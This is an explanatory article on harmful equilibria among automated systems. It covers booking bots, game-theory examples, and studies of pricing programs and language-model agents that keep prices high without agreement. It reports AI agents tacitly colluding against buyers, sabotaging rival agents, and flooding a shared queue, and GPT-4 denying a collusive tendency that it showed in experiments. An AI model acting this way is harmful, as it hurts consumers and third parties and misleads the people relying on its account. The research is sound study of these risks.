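# Harmful equilibria between automated processes in everyday life

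## What is a harmful equilibrium between automated processes?

A harmful equilibrium between automated processes is a stable pattern of behaviour among software systems that leaves somebody worse off than another attainable pattern would. It is stable because no party can do better for itself by changing only its own system. Here, an automated process is software that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human review of each case. Examples range from a simple pricing rule to an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts towards a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Economists studied such patterns among people and firms long before software was involved, and most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

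*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings because this gets their own users more confirmed seats. The restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and pricing programs adjust to the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, prices have surged for seats that do not exist, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner. None of the programs has malfunctioned, and each has done well on the objective its owner gave it.

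Parts of this have already happened. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants were struggling with automated reservation requests in November 2026, just as Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in the country. Bots that grab tables for resale are an older problem. In *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*, published by the large booking platform Resy, the owners of the 50-seat restaurant Don Angie explain that when bots fail to resell a reservation, it becomes a no-show, often too late to fill the table. In Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*, Resy's representative says scalping affects fewer than 2% of restaurants on the platform and credits a task force with halving the no-shows that bots cause. These figures cover only scalping,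 not the newer use of AI assistants by ordinary diners. The full spiral, with restaurants overbooking in response and surge prices added, remains a thought experiment.

### Two small games

Two invented games show what kind of trap this is. The payoffs are made up, and higher numbers are better for the principal.

In the table game, A and B are booking assistants with one user each. An assistant can hold one table for the evening, or hold three and let its user decide at the last minute. The first number in each cell goes to A's user, the second to B's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme version, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one.

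| | B holds one | B holds three |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds one** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A holds three** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds one table, A's user gets 3 when A holds one and 4 when A holds three. If B holds three, A's user gets 1 when A holds one and 2 when A holds three. Holding three therefore gives A's user one more point whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both assistants hold three tables and each user gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both assistants had held one.

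An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no party can improve on for itself by changing alone. We can look for one by checking each cell. From 3, 3 either assistant gains by switching to three tables. From 1, 4 or 4, 1 the assistant with a single table gains by switching. From 2, 2 neither gains by switching, so this is the game's only equilibrium, and it is worse for both assistants than 3, 3. The game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by making a choice that leaves all worse off when all make it. More specifically, it is a prisoner's dilemma.

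Going from one table to three gains an assistant's own user one point and loses the other user two, whatever the other assistant does (the other user drops from 3 to 1, or from 4 to 2). Economists call this loss an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who causes it. A would stop at one table if its objective subtracted the other user's loss from its own user's gain, but it doesn't. The grid also leaves out the restaurant and the diner who has no assistant.

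In the format game, two firms each choose whether to keep their records in a shared data format or a private one. The private format always gives a firm a payoff of 3. The shared format gives it 4 if the other firm also chooses it, and 0 otherwise.

| | Y shared | Y private |
|---|---|---|
| **X shared** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **X private** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here both-shared is an equilibrium, since a firm that leaves it drops from 4 to 3. Both-private is an equilibrium as well, since a firm that leaves it drops from 3 to 0. Firms stuck at 3, 3 are suffering a coordination failure: they have ended up in the worse of several possible equilibria. (The term also covers parties who fail to fit their actions together at all, as when one firm shares and the other does not.)

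If X thinks Y will share with probability *p*, sharing is worth 4*p* to X on average and the private format is worth 3, so X shares only if *p* is above 3/4. A firm that is 70% sure its partner will share therefore stays private. Two sensible firms can remain in the worse pattern for years because sharing requires so much trust for a gain of one point.

The restaurant trade has something close to this. According to a letter about booking platforms sent to Washington State's attorney general and quoted in the trade publication Restaurant Dive, restaurants without real interoperability face double bookings, overwritten reservations and having to retype guests' details.

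The two games call for different remedies. In the format game, an announcement may be enough. X has nothing to gain by lying about its plans, because its payoff from staying private is 3 whatever Y does. Y can therefore believe X, and once both share, neither has a reason to stop. An announcement does not work in the table game, because whoever promises to hold only one table can gain a point every evening by breaking the promise. Somebody has to change the payoffs or keep enforcing the promise.

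### Traps, comfortable arrangements, faults and loops

In both games, the participants suffer. Some harmful equilibria instead benefit the participants and hurt outsiders, as when rival sellers' pricing programs keep prices high by responding to one another without any agreement (tacit collusion). The mathematics of stability is the same in both cases, but the politics differ. Users caught in the table game would welcome a rule that limits everyone to one table. Sellers who benefit from high prices will resist a rule that ends them, so pressure has to come from customers, competitors or the state. A description of an equilibrium as harmful should always specify whom it harms, and this can include both participants and outsiders. For example, phantom bookings hurt the users who make them as well as walk-in customers.

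A harmful equilibrium also differs from a faulty system. If an assistant books the wrong date, its developer can fix it and its user is better off at once, whatever other assistants do. In the table game, a developer who changes only A, so that it holds one table, leaves A's user with 1 instead of 2. As a rough test, the problem is a fault if fixing one system alone helps its principal. If that change hurts the principal, the problem lies in how the systems behave together.

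In a runaway loop, two or more systems react to each other so that a quantity keeps growing or falling. Such a loop is not an equilibrium because it has no resting point. Real systems do not always fit clearly into one category or the other. Hammond and colleagues warn that a static picture of equilibria misses much of what adaptive agents do, and Trivedi and colleagues treat equilibrium as something that keeps shifting and that a society may never quite reach. The concept is still useful because it identifies bad outcomes that will not end on their own.

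### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most widely used classification of such failures comes from a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues. It sorts them by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives match.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but choose incompatible actions. Traffic works if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but not if drivers mix the two. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. One learned the American rule (pull to the right) and the other the Indian rule (pull to the left). Pairs of models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each model had learned its own country's rule well.

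Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome among agents with partly differing objectives that could be better for some without being worse for anyone. The 2, 2 outcome of the table game counts as conflict even though no one fights. Collusion is cooperation where we want competition, typically at the expense of a third party. The format game is closest to miscoordination, although its firms do not strictly share an objective, since X loses nothing from its 3 when Y gets 0.

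These categories matter because they call for different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, argues that standards and protocols can cure miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion follow from the agents' incentives and will appear regardless of safety training. Hammond and colleagues similarly expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, and note that greater capability may worsen conflict and collusion. The claim that conflict and collusion will appear regardless of training is too strong. It holds for agents that do nothing except maximise their own payoff, and language models vary in how closely they fit that description. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one company's model maintained high cooperation over many generations of a repeated dilemma, while cooperation declined with another company's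 model.

The same report lists conditions that make all three failures likelier, and five of them bear on everyday life:

- Information asymmetries: one side has knowledge that the other lacks and may have a reason to hide it.
- Network effects: the way systems connect, or their sameness, turns a small local change into a large general one. One form is monoculture, in which many deciders rely on the same or very similar models, so that their errors coincide.
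- Selection pressures: competition and repeated retraining favour systems with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: systems that adapt to each other produce feedback that nobody planned.
- Commitment and trust: parties cannot make believable promises and so miss mutual gains, or they use binding commitments as threats.

### What automation changes

Harmful equilibria don't strictly require software, since people also overbook, hoard and hide things from one another without it. Automation changes the conditions under which they do so, and the biggest change is probably in how much time, effort or money one more action takes.

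Holding two extra tables used to take two extra phone calls and some embarrassment about cancelling the bookings. If that effort takes away 1.5 points in the table game, holding three tables against a rival with one yields 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, while holding one yields 3. Against a rival with three, holding three yields 0.5 and holding one yields 1. Both users therefore hold one table and get 3. The dilemma exists only while the extra effort takes away less than one point, and an assistant reduces it to almost zero. Automation can thus create a trap that did not exist when people with the same desires made the calls themselves.

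Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. That is more than 20,000 requests for each accepted job, far more than people would submit by hand.

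Speed is related but does its own damage. Resy's representative told Fox Business that no human can make 100 reservations within two seconds, which is how the platform spots a bot. Trivedi and colleagues point to the mismatch that follows: a company can change an AI system's policy in days, while new skills, habits and laws take anything from weeks to years. A bad pattern can be well established before the people who might change the rules have noticed it. (Fast systems are also quick to correct, provided someone has both the wish and the authority.)

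Many automated processes are alike, because developers can copy a program at will and many agents run on a handful of underlying models. Anthropic found that when 30 agents on the same model started a joint software project at the same time, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. This was harmless, but the same tendency can lead many agents to share one agent's poor judgement. In theory, copies could also help each other. If two assistants are certain to choose alike, the only possible outcomes in the table game are 3, 3 and 2, 2, and some decision theorists argue that each assistant should therefore hold one table. But similar agents can also make the same bad choice. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, with poor results for all. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary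 more, since they will have different instructions and different makers.

Repeated dealings are the oldest remedy for social dilemmas, but they work less well when the parties can't identify each other. Suppose that after each night the two assistants will meet again with probability *d*. Each holds one table as long as the other does, and holds three for ever after a breach. Restraint is worth 3 a night, an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*). A breach brings 4 once and then 2 a night, an expected total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint does at least as well if *d* is at least one half, which is a modest requirement for neighbours or regular suppliers. But the calculation holds only if each assistant can recognise the other from one night to the next. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Dave Strauss, co-owner of the restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a booking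 call from what sounded like a human and learned that it was an AI only by asking. Trivedi and colleagues use the difficulty of recognising counterparties to argue against the hopeful view that competition will weed out uncooperative systems. Selection can favour cooperation where partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish breaches, but AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and an operator can retrain an agent or redeploy it behind a shell company.

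Last, people get tired and let things go. A customer gives up after the third letter, or a clerk waives a small fee because the caller sounds upset. This looks inefficient, but it also ends many disputes. Software doesn't get tired, and it shows forbearance only to the extent that its makers build it in. Some newer models do show a version of it. Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, and all the models it tried began by sabotaging one another. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not settle. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Automated processes can therefore show forbearance, but it isn't safe to assume that they will.

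### Why a system can pass its tests and still fail

Developers mostly train and test a system on things that do not change in response to its behavior, such as historical records, a frozen scoring model, or a fixed set of exam questions. Trivedi and colleagues find three assumptions in this practice: the environment runs independently of what the system does, data after release will resemble data before it, and other actors can be predicted and exploited but do not respond with strategies of their own. Their paper's title calls this approach solipsistic.

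Suppose A's developer in the table game runs such a test on last year's booking records, from a time when every assistant held one table. On those records, holding one table scores 3 and holding three scores 4, so the developer releases the version that holds three. It scores 4 at first. Then B's developer, whose users have fallen to 1, makes the same change, and everyone scores 2, a loss of one point where the test had shown a gain of one. Trivedi and colleagues define the "train-test-deploy gap" as performance on historical data minus performance once others have responded, which here is 4 − 2 = 2.

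Their formal argument splits the result into a direct effect, with everyone else held still (here +1), and an effect through other parties' responses (here −2). They call a system self-undermining when the adjustment that most improves its test score lowers its score after release. They show that this happens if others respond strongly enough and their responses hurt the system that provoked them. The second condition does not always hold. In the format game, if both start private and X switches to sharing, Y's best reply is to share too, which raises X's score from 0 to 4. A fixed-world test, which approves the harmful step in the other game, rejects this helpful one because on historical data sharing scores 0, compared with 3 for staying private.

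Trivedi and colleagues doubt that developers can simply predict how others will adapt, because large deployments create unprecedented situations, people respond to the predictions themselves, and the combinations soon become too many to compute. Even accurate prediction may not help. In the table game, A can easily predict what B will do, but this helps only if B's restraint depends on A's. If B will hold three tables regardless, knowing this only confirms that A should hold three as well.

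It is also not enough for each system to be aligned, in the sense of faithfully pursuing what its principal intends. Suppose that in the format game a vendor sells both firms a program that raises the value of a private format from 3 to 3.8. Sharing by both firms is still an equilibrium and the best outcome, since 4 is more than 3.8. But a firm now needs to be more than 95% sure that its partner will share before it does so itself, up from 75%. A rumour could then move both firms to the private format, even though the program worked as intended. Trivedi and colleagues call the fall in welfare from such a shift "equilibrium selection risk", and stress that it can arise even when no single action by the system is misaligned.

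As a remedy, they propose testing systems against counterparties that adapt, though they say no existing method meets all the requirements. Such tests are difficult because the score depends on who the counterparties are, how fast they learn and how far ahead they reason. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the Hammond taxonomy in 2025, noted that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's in London, made the same complaint in August 2026, saying that nobody can understand a traffic jam by studying one car. Part of the obstacle is that the agents that meet in a market come from different companies. Three researchers at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI pointed out in 2025 that no framework required those companies to test their agents against one another's,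 or gave them the means to do it.

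## How can pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement?

Tacit collusion can last if each seller expects the others to answer a price cut with a cut of their own. Undercutting then wins customers only until the rivals respond, and after that everyone earns less. Owners of petrol stations on opposite corners of a junction, for instance, priced this way long before computers. Pricing software changes how quickly and reliably rivals respond.

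### When a high price holds

Suppose two firms each set a price every period. If both charge the low, competitive price, each earns 10 per period. If both charge a high price, each earns 15. If one charges the low price while the other charges the high price, the first earns 22 and the second earns 4. In a single period, the firms face the same dilemma as the booking assistants. Each firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does (22 rather than 15, or 10 rather than 4), so both charge it and earn 10.

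As with the booking assistants, repetition can make restraint pay. Suppose both firms charge the high price until one of them undercuts, and price competitively for ever after. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period. It is below 1 because firms prefer money sooner and because the market may not last. Staying at the high price is worth 15/(1 − *d*) in total. Undercutting brings 22 once and 10 in every later period. The high price therefore holds if

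15/(1 − *d*) ≥ 22 + 10*d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 15 ≥ 22 − 12*d*, so *d* must be at least 7/12, or about 0.58. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. One period of low prices isn't enough, because the undercutter loses 5 after gaining 7. Two periods are enough if *d* is at least about 0.79.

How hard it is for *d* to reach 7/12 depends on how often the firms reprice. A firm that values next year's profit at half of this year's has a *d* of 0.5 if both firms reprice once a year, and the high price collapses. If they reprice monthly with the same patience, *d* is the twelfth root of 0.5, about 0.94, and the high price holds easily because a rival can respond to a price cut within a month instead of a year.

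The same effect appears in total profits, with the figures as daily profits and no discounting. If the rival takes 30 days to respond, undercutting gains 210, and 42 days of low prices wipe that out. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain is about 0.3, and less than an hour and a half of low prices wipes it out.

Firms will not necessarily arrive at the high price, because charging the competitive price for ever is also an equilibrium. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the theory of repeated games identifies the outcomes that can last. It does not predict which of them a particular learning process will reach, so finding out requires running the programs.

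### How learning programs got there

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave each of two simulated firms a simple learning program and let the programs compete until their behaviour stopped changing. The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. They had no information about demand, could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

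Each program keeps a table. A row stands for a situation, here the pair of prices that the firms charged last period, and a column stands for a price the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best-rated prices afterwards. Every period then runs as follows:

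1. The program finds the row for last period's prices. It either charges the price with the highest estimate in that row or, with some probability, picks a price at random.
2. It receives its profit and moves to the row for the new pair of prices.
3. It corrects the one cell it has just used. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and fresh evidence, which is this period's profit plus the discounted value of the best cell in the new row.
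4. The probability of a random price shrinks slightly.

Punishment affects the third step. With a discount factor of 0.95, earning 15 for ever in the example above is worth 300 and earning 10 for ever is worth 200. Suppose a program's table also rates undercutting at 300. The program tries it, earns 22 once and sets off a lasting price war that reduces its earnings to 10. If new evidence has a weight of 0.15, as in the case that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, the estimate drops to 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (22 + 0.95 × 200) = 286.8. Repeated experiences like this move it towards 212, far below the 300 for holding the price. The program can learn this without any concept of retaliation, as long as its rival does retaliate.

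Two such programs are not guaranteed to settle into stable behavior, because each is learning about a rival that is also changing. In practice, nearly all of them did. Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain on a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (the profit of a monopolist that owned both firms). Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%, and in their main case it was 85%. If the monopoly profit in the example above is 15 per firm, an 85% gain gives each firm 14.25 instead of the competitive 10.

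More competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it, with a gain of 64% for three firms and 56% for four. In older laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four or more, although in some recent experiments people have done about as well as the programs. Of the market conditions tested, the biggest obstacle was a rival that entered and left at random, which pushed the gain below 60%.

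High profits alone do not prove collusion, so the economists tested how the programs responded to a price cut. Once a pair of programs had settled, they forced one to undercut the other for a single period, then let it choose prices from its own table again. The other program cut its price in the next period. From one common starting price, it cut by about 13%, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the firm that made it. After a small forced cut, both programs went even lower before raising their prices again, which would be strange if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

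The main weakness of this result is how long the programs take to learn. At middling settings they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but coordination was largely specific to the pair of programs that had trained together. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

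### Language models need no training period

Language models come already trained, so this obstacle largely disappears. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last revised August 2026) describes an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of simulated market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits for the last 100 periods, and notes it had written to itself. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention rivals' reactions, price wars or cooperation. The agents could not communicate and were not told that their competitor was a machine.

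Prices rose above the competitive level quickly and consistently, but how far they rose depended on small differences in the wording of the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Both led to high prices, but the first led to substantially higher ones, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with the first version also answered that a lower price sells more, so they did not lack that knowledge.

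The agents may keep prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their written plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Sixty per cent of these came from agents with the instructions that produced higher prices. The plans might not have affected the prices, so the researchers tested this by rewinding the simulations to an early period, replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and letting it set the price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopolist's markup over cost.

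That experiment also wiped the agent's other notes, which might have affected the price by itself. But when the researchers repeated it with sentences about undercutting, wiping the same notes, prices fell by almost exactly as much, so the content of the sentence evidently matters. The effect is modest, and explicit talk of price wars is rare, so fear of a price war is one cause of the high prices but probably not the only one. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

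Warnings about price wars work on people too. Many online sellers use repricers, simple tools that follow rules such as "match the lowest competitor". The companies that sell these tools often advise customers to avoid price wars. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people designed such rules on a mock dashboard. The final data included 966 participants. Two sellers' rules competed for 50 periods at prices from 2 to 10, and the cheaper seller made the sale. If both charge 2, each earns 1 per period on average, and if both charge 10, each earns 5. Any price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium.

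A short warning about price wars raised average prices, while neutral advice from a chatbot made no significant difference. Prices rose most when sellers had a button that filled in a matching strategy with a starting price of 10, along with an explanation that both sellers would profit if both used it. When language models designed the rules instead, models that reason at length before answering reached substantially higher prices than the human sellers did, while models without that ability priced low.

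How a firm connects a model to its market also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues studied a market where high prices should be harder to sustain, because the products are identical and all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price each period kept prices high. Two agents drifted towards competitive prices when each received a summary of its own past profits and issued a range of prices with probabilities, which the software then used for many periods. A firm might well choose the second arrangement just because it needs fewer calls to the model and costs less to run.

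### One shared AI or several different ones

The sellers in these experiments mostly ran copies of the same program, but real competitors often buy theirs from different vendors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four-firm markets using one cheap version each of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum. The study ran 11 combinations 20 times each, with 200 periods per run.

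When all four firms ran the same model, those using Claude earned 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, those using Gemini 72% and those using DeepSeek 24%. Firms using GPT earned none of it, because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers to gain. Their buyers still paid high prices, which a regulator who looked only at profits would miss.

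Mixing different models in a market did not lower collusion on average. Gemini opened at high prices and led others to raise theirs, so markets that included it were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Claude opened lower and cut its prices when its rivals did. Only the market with one firm running each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, the model that raised the price earned less than its collusive partners because they priced a few cents below it and it responded to only about one in five new undercuts.

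Other differences between sellers seem to weaken collusion more. In the experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, language-model agents priced 22% above the competitive level when they were alike. The figure fell to 10% when one seller was less patient than the other and to 7% when one had better data. These results are compatible with Lee's, where the firms ran different models but had the same information and instructions. If this holds more widely, which model each seller uses matters less than whether the sellers have the same information and are equally patient.

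Prices can also stay high without any retaliation when competitors use the same AI, which is a monoculture in the sense used earlier. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers who take recommendations from one AI, which its maker regularly retrains on the results. In a simplified version with the payoffs from above, suppose the AI recommends the high price half the time, and let *x* be the chance that both sellers receive the same recommendation. A seller told to price high earns 15*x* + 4(1 − *x*) on average, and a seller told to price low earns 10*x* + 22(1 − *x*). The high recommendation does better if *x* is above 18/23, or about 78%. Retraining on the results then leads the AI to recommend high prices more often, though neither seller has asked for this and the AI's maker may not have noticed.

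Cao and Hu's full model also has a threshold, which depends on how faithfully the AI's outputs follow its underlying tendency. Below it, only competitive pricing is stable. Above it, high and low prices are both stable, and the AI's initial tendency determines which emerges. Makers of AI have good reasons to want consistent outputs, but in this model consistency pushes the market over the threshold. Random variation in the recommendations, a second AI provider, or sellers who ignore the advice all push it back. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, which finds that when prices are tailored to each customer, consumers are worse off the more closely the firms' programs correlate. Both results are theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured how near any real market is to such a threshold.

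### Evidence from real markets

Pricing software is common enough for its effects on prices to matter. According to Hillenbrand and colleagues, the European Commission reported in 2017 that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and two-thirds of those firms used pricing software. Most pricing software follows simple rules and does not learn.

The best-known field study, by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024), looked at German petrol markets with two competing stations. According to Lee, margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. An early version of the study, from 2020, put the increase at 28%. Companies do not publish whether they use the software, so the economists inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station priced, and they may have misclassified some stations. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why the software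 would raise a station's margin only once its competitor has it too.

Software can also raise prices when only one seller is fast. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) studied sellers who reprice at different speeds and, in Lee's summary, showed that this difference raises all their prices. In an invented example, two sellers have no costs, and each sells 42 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If both set prices at the same moment, each charges 14 and earns 392. If instead one reprices weekly and the other hourly, the slow seller can work out that its rival will respond to whatever price it sets, and that a low price will lead the rival to charge less too. The slow seller does best to charge 15, and the fast seller's best response is 14.25. The slow seller then earns 393.75 and the fast one 406.13. Buyers pay more at both shops, although neither program punishes the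 other or learns anything.

Rent-setting software gives competing landlords a shared source of pricing advice. The American company RealPage collects rental data on a large scale and recommends rents to landlords. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) cite work by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim as evidence that using such information can raise rents and tenants' spending. Competitors in Cao and Hu's model also take advice from one source, but here the source also draws on data from the competitors themselves.

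The timing of price changes may also affect collusion. Since 2001 Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, so that drivers can compare them. Germany made prices public without requiring simultaneous changes. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) reports that most academic studies find that the Australian rule led to higher prices and tacit collusion, while the German one helped competition. The two countries differ in other ways, but in the paper's simulations, collusion also weakened when learning programs repriced at unrelated moments. It survived best where each program could see its rival's current price.

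### Is it punishment or just poor learning?

Some economists doubt that laboratory programs collude at all. A program that stops experimenting too early may keep its price high only because it never learned that a lower one would earn more. Neither firm is then deterring the other, and both are making a mistake. Conjeaud and colleagues list several studies that trace apparently collusive prices to too little experimentation. They also cite work in which programs "punished" price increases as well as price cuts, so the punishment looks more like a general reaction to anything unusual than a strategy.

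*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) shows in theory how sellers can mistakenly learn to keep prices high. Each seller in the model estimates how its sales depend on its own price and ignores its rival's price. If both happen to raise prices together, each loses few customers because the other has become more expensive too, and each wrongly concludes that its customers hardly care about price. Sellers that experiment too little with their prices can get stuck at almost any price, including one close to the monopoly price, but prices become competitive if the sellers keep varying them enough.

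Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. If their programs were just bad at learning, they should also have priced high in markets where collusion is impossible. So they removed the programs' memory, which makes punishment impossible, and the profit gain all but disappeared. When they instead made the programs short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.35, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%. In the main case, about half of the pairs were playing exact best responses to each other, and the rest were on average very close to doing so. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues later replied to critics in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion, and they attribute the disagreement to a different way of exploring.

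The Q-learning evidence therefore supports punishment as an explanation better than the critics allow, at least for programs that can see past prices and explore for a long time. For simpler programs, the critics are probably right. It is less clear whether language models keep prices high through punishment. In Fish and colleagues' runs, agents lowered their prices after a rival did, and responded more strongly under the instructions that led to higher profits. But nobody has checked their behaviour as completely as one can check a Q-learning program's table of 3,375 cells.

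In the example above, buyers pay the same high price whether the two firms have never tried a low price or deter each other from cutting prices. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) reports a small simulation in which buyers were worse off than under competitive pricing in all 16 conditions, though it does not treat the results as proof of collusion. In one condition, when production costs fell, one seller lowered its price by only 56% of the saving and the other by only 44%.

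The distinction does matter for how long the high price lasts. A firm stuck through poor learning can gain by fixing its own program, so its problem is a fault by the previous section's test. Wu and Zeevi find that sellers who take rivals' prices into account earn more than those who ignore them, and that prices become competitive once all sellers do this. Better software therefore ends this kind of high price, but not the kind where a firm that changes alone loses money. The reasoning models in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment suggest that better software could make that second problem worse.

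### What pricing software is good for

Fixed prices can leave hotel rooms empty and food unsold, and pricing software can reduce this waste. Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms charges 100 every night and fills 60 rooms on a quiet Tuesday. If software cuts the price to 80 and 90 rooms fill, revenue rises from 6,000 to 7,200, 30 more guests get a room, and the original 60 save 20 each. Shops face the same problem with food close to its sell-by date. None of these gains depends on rivals keeping their prices high. Calder-Wang and Kim found similar adjustments in American apartment buildings, alongside the higher rents. Buildings with the software raised rents more than others in good times and lowered them more in bad times. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) describes self-learning pricing programs as both a source of efficiency and a cause for concern.

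Many programs also compete hard. Bichler and colleagues matched seven standard learning programs against each other and themselves in their market with identical products. One of the seven kept prices near the ceiling when it faced a copy of itself, but 5 of the 7 pairings that included it ended at competitive prices, as did 20 of the 21 without it. These programs mostly rate a price by the profit it has brought and make no estimate of how it will change the rival's next move, so they have no reason to hold back from undercutting. (They can be slow about it, and some pairings took millions of periods.)

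Higher margins after adoption therefore do not prove harm, since a firm that manages its stock better should earn more. However, the German result weakens this defence, because margins did not rise at stations that adopted alone, which should also have gained from better stock control or quicker reactions to demand. A fair test of any pricing program would measure the gains from responding to competitors separately from the gains from responding to customers and costs.

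### Where the law stands

Competition law mainly forbids agreements, and a firm that sees its rival's price and decides not to undercut it hasn't made one. Early legal analyses cited by Conjeaud and colleagues concluded that tacit collusion by autonomous programs does not breach the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. Authorities could tolerate this gap partly because they thought tacit collusion was very hard for people to achieve. Calvano and colleagues argue that software weakens this justification. They also note that authorities can demand a firm's program and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which they could not do with a sales manager.

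Antitrust law applies more easily to shared software, because each competitor has a contract with the same supplier. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. Under the settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents, and would train its models on their non-public data only if it was at least a year old. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry if competitors use them as part of a conspiracy or if someone coerces a business into adopting the recommended price. These measures do not cover sellers that each run their own program and watch public prices, which is the case that Calvano and colleagues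 and Fish and colleagues studied.

Restricting data may also raise the profits of pricing programs. Wang and Ye simulated two learning programs in a market where demand changes at random and an outside supplier can either reveal the level of demand or withhold it. In standard theory, patient firms collude more profitably when they know the state of demand, but the patient programs earned more when the supplier told them nothing. Because the study concerned information about demand rather than rivals' private records, it isn't an argument against the RealPage terms themselves, but it is a reason to test a data rule on actual pricing programs before relying on it.

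American enforcers have made clear that they will not accept ignorance as a defence. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. But a small merchant cannot easily find out what the model does. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiments.

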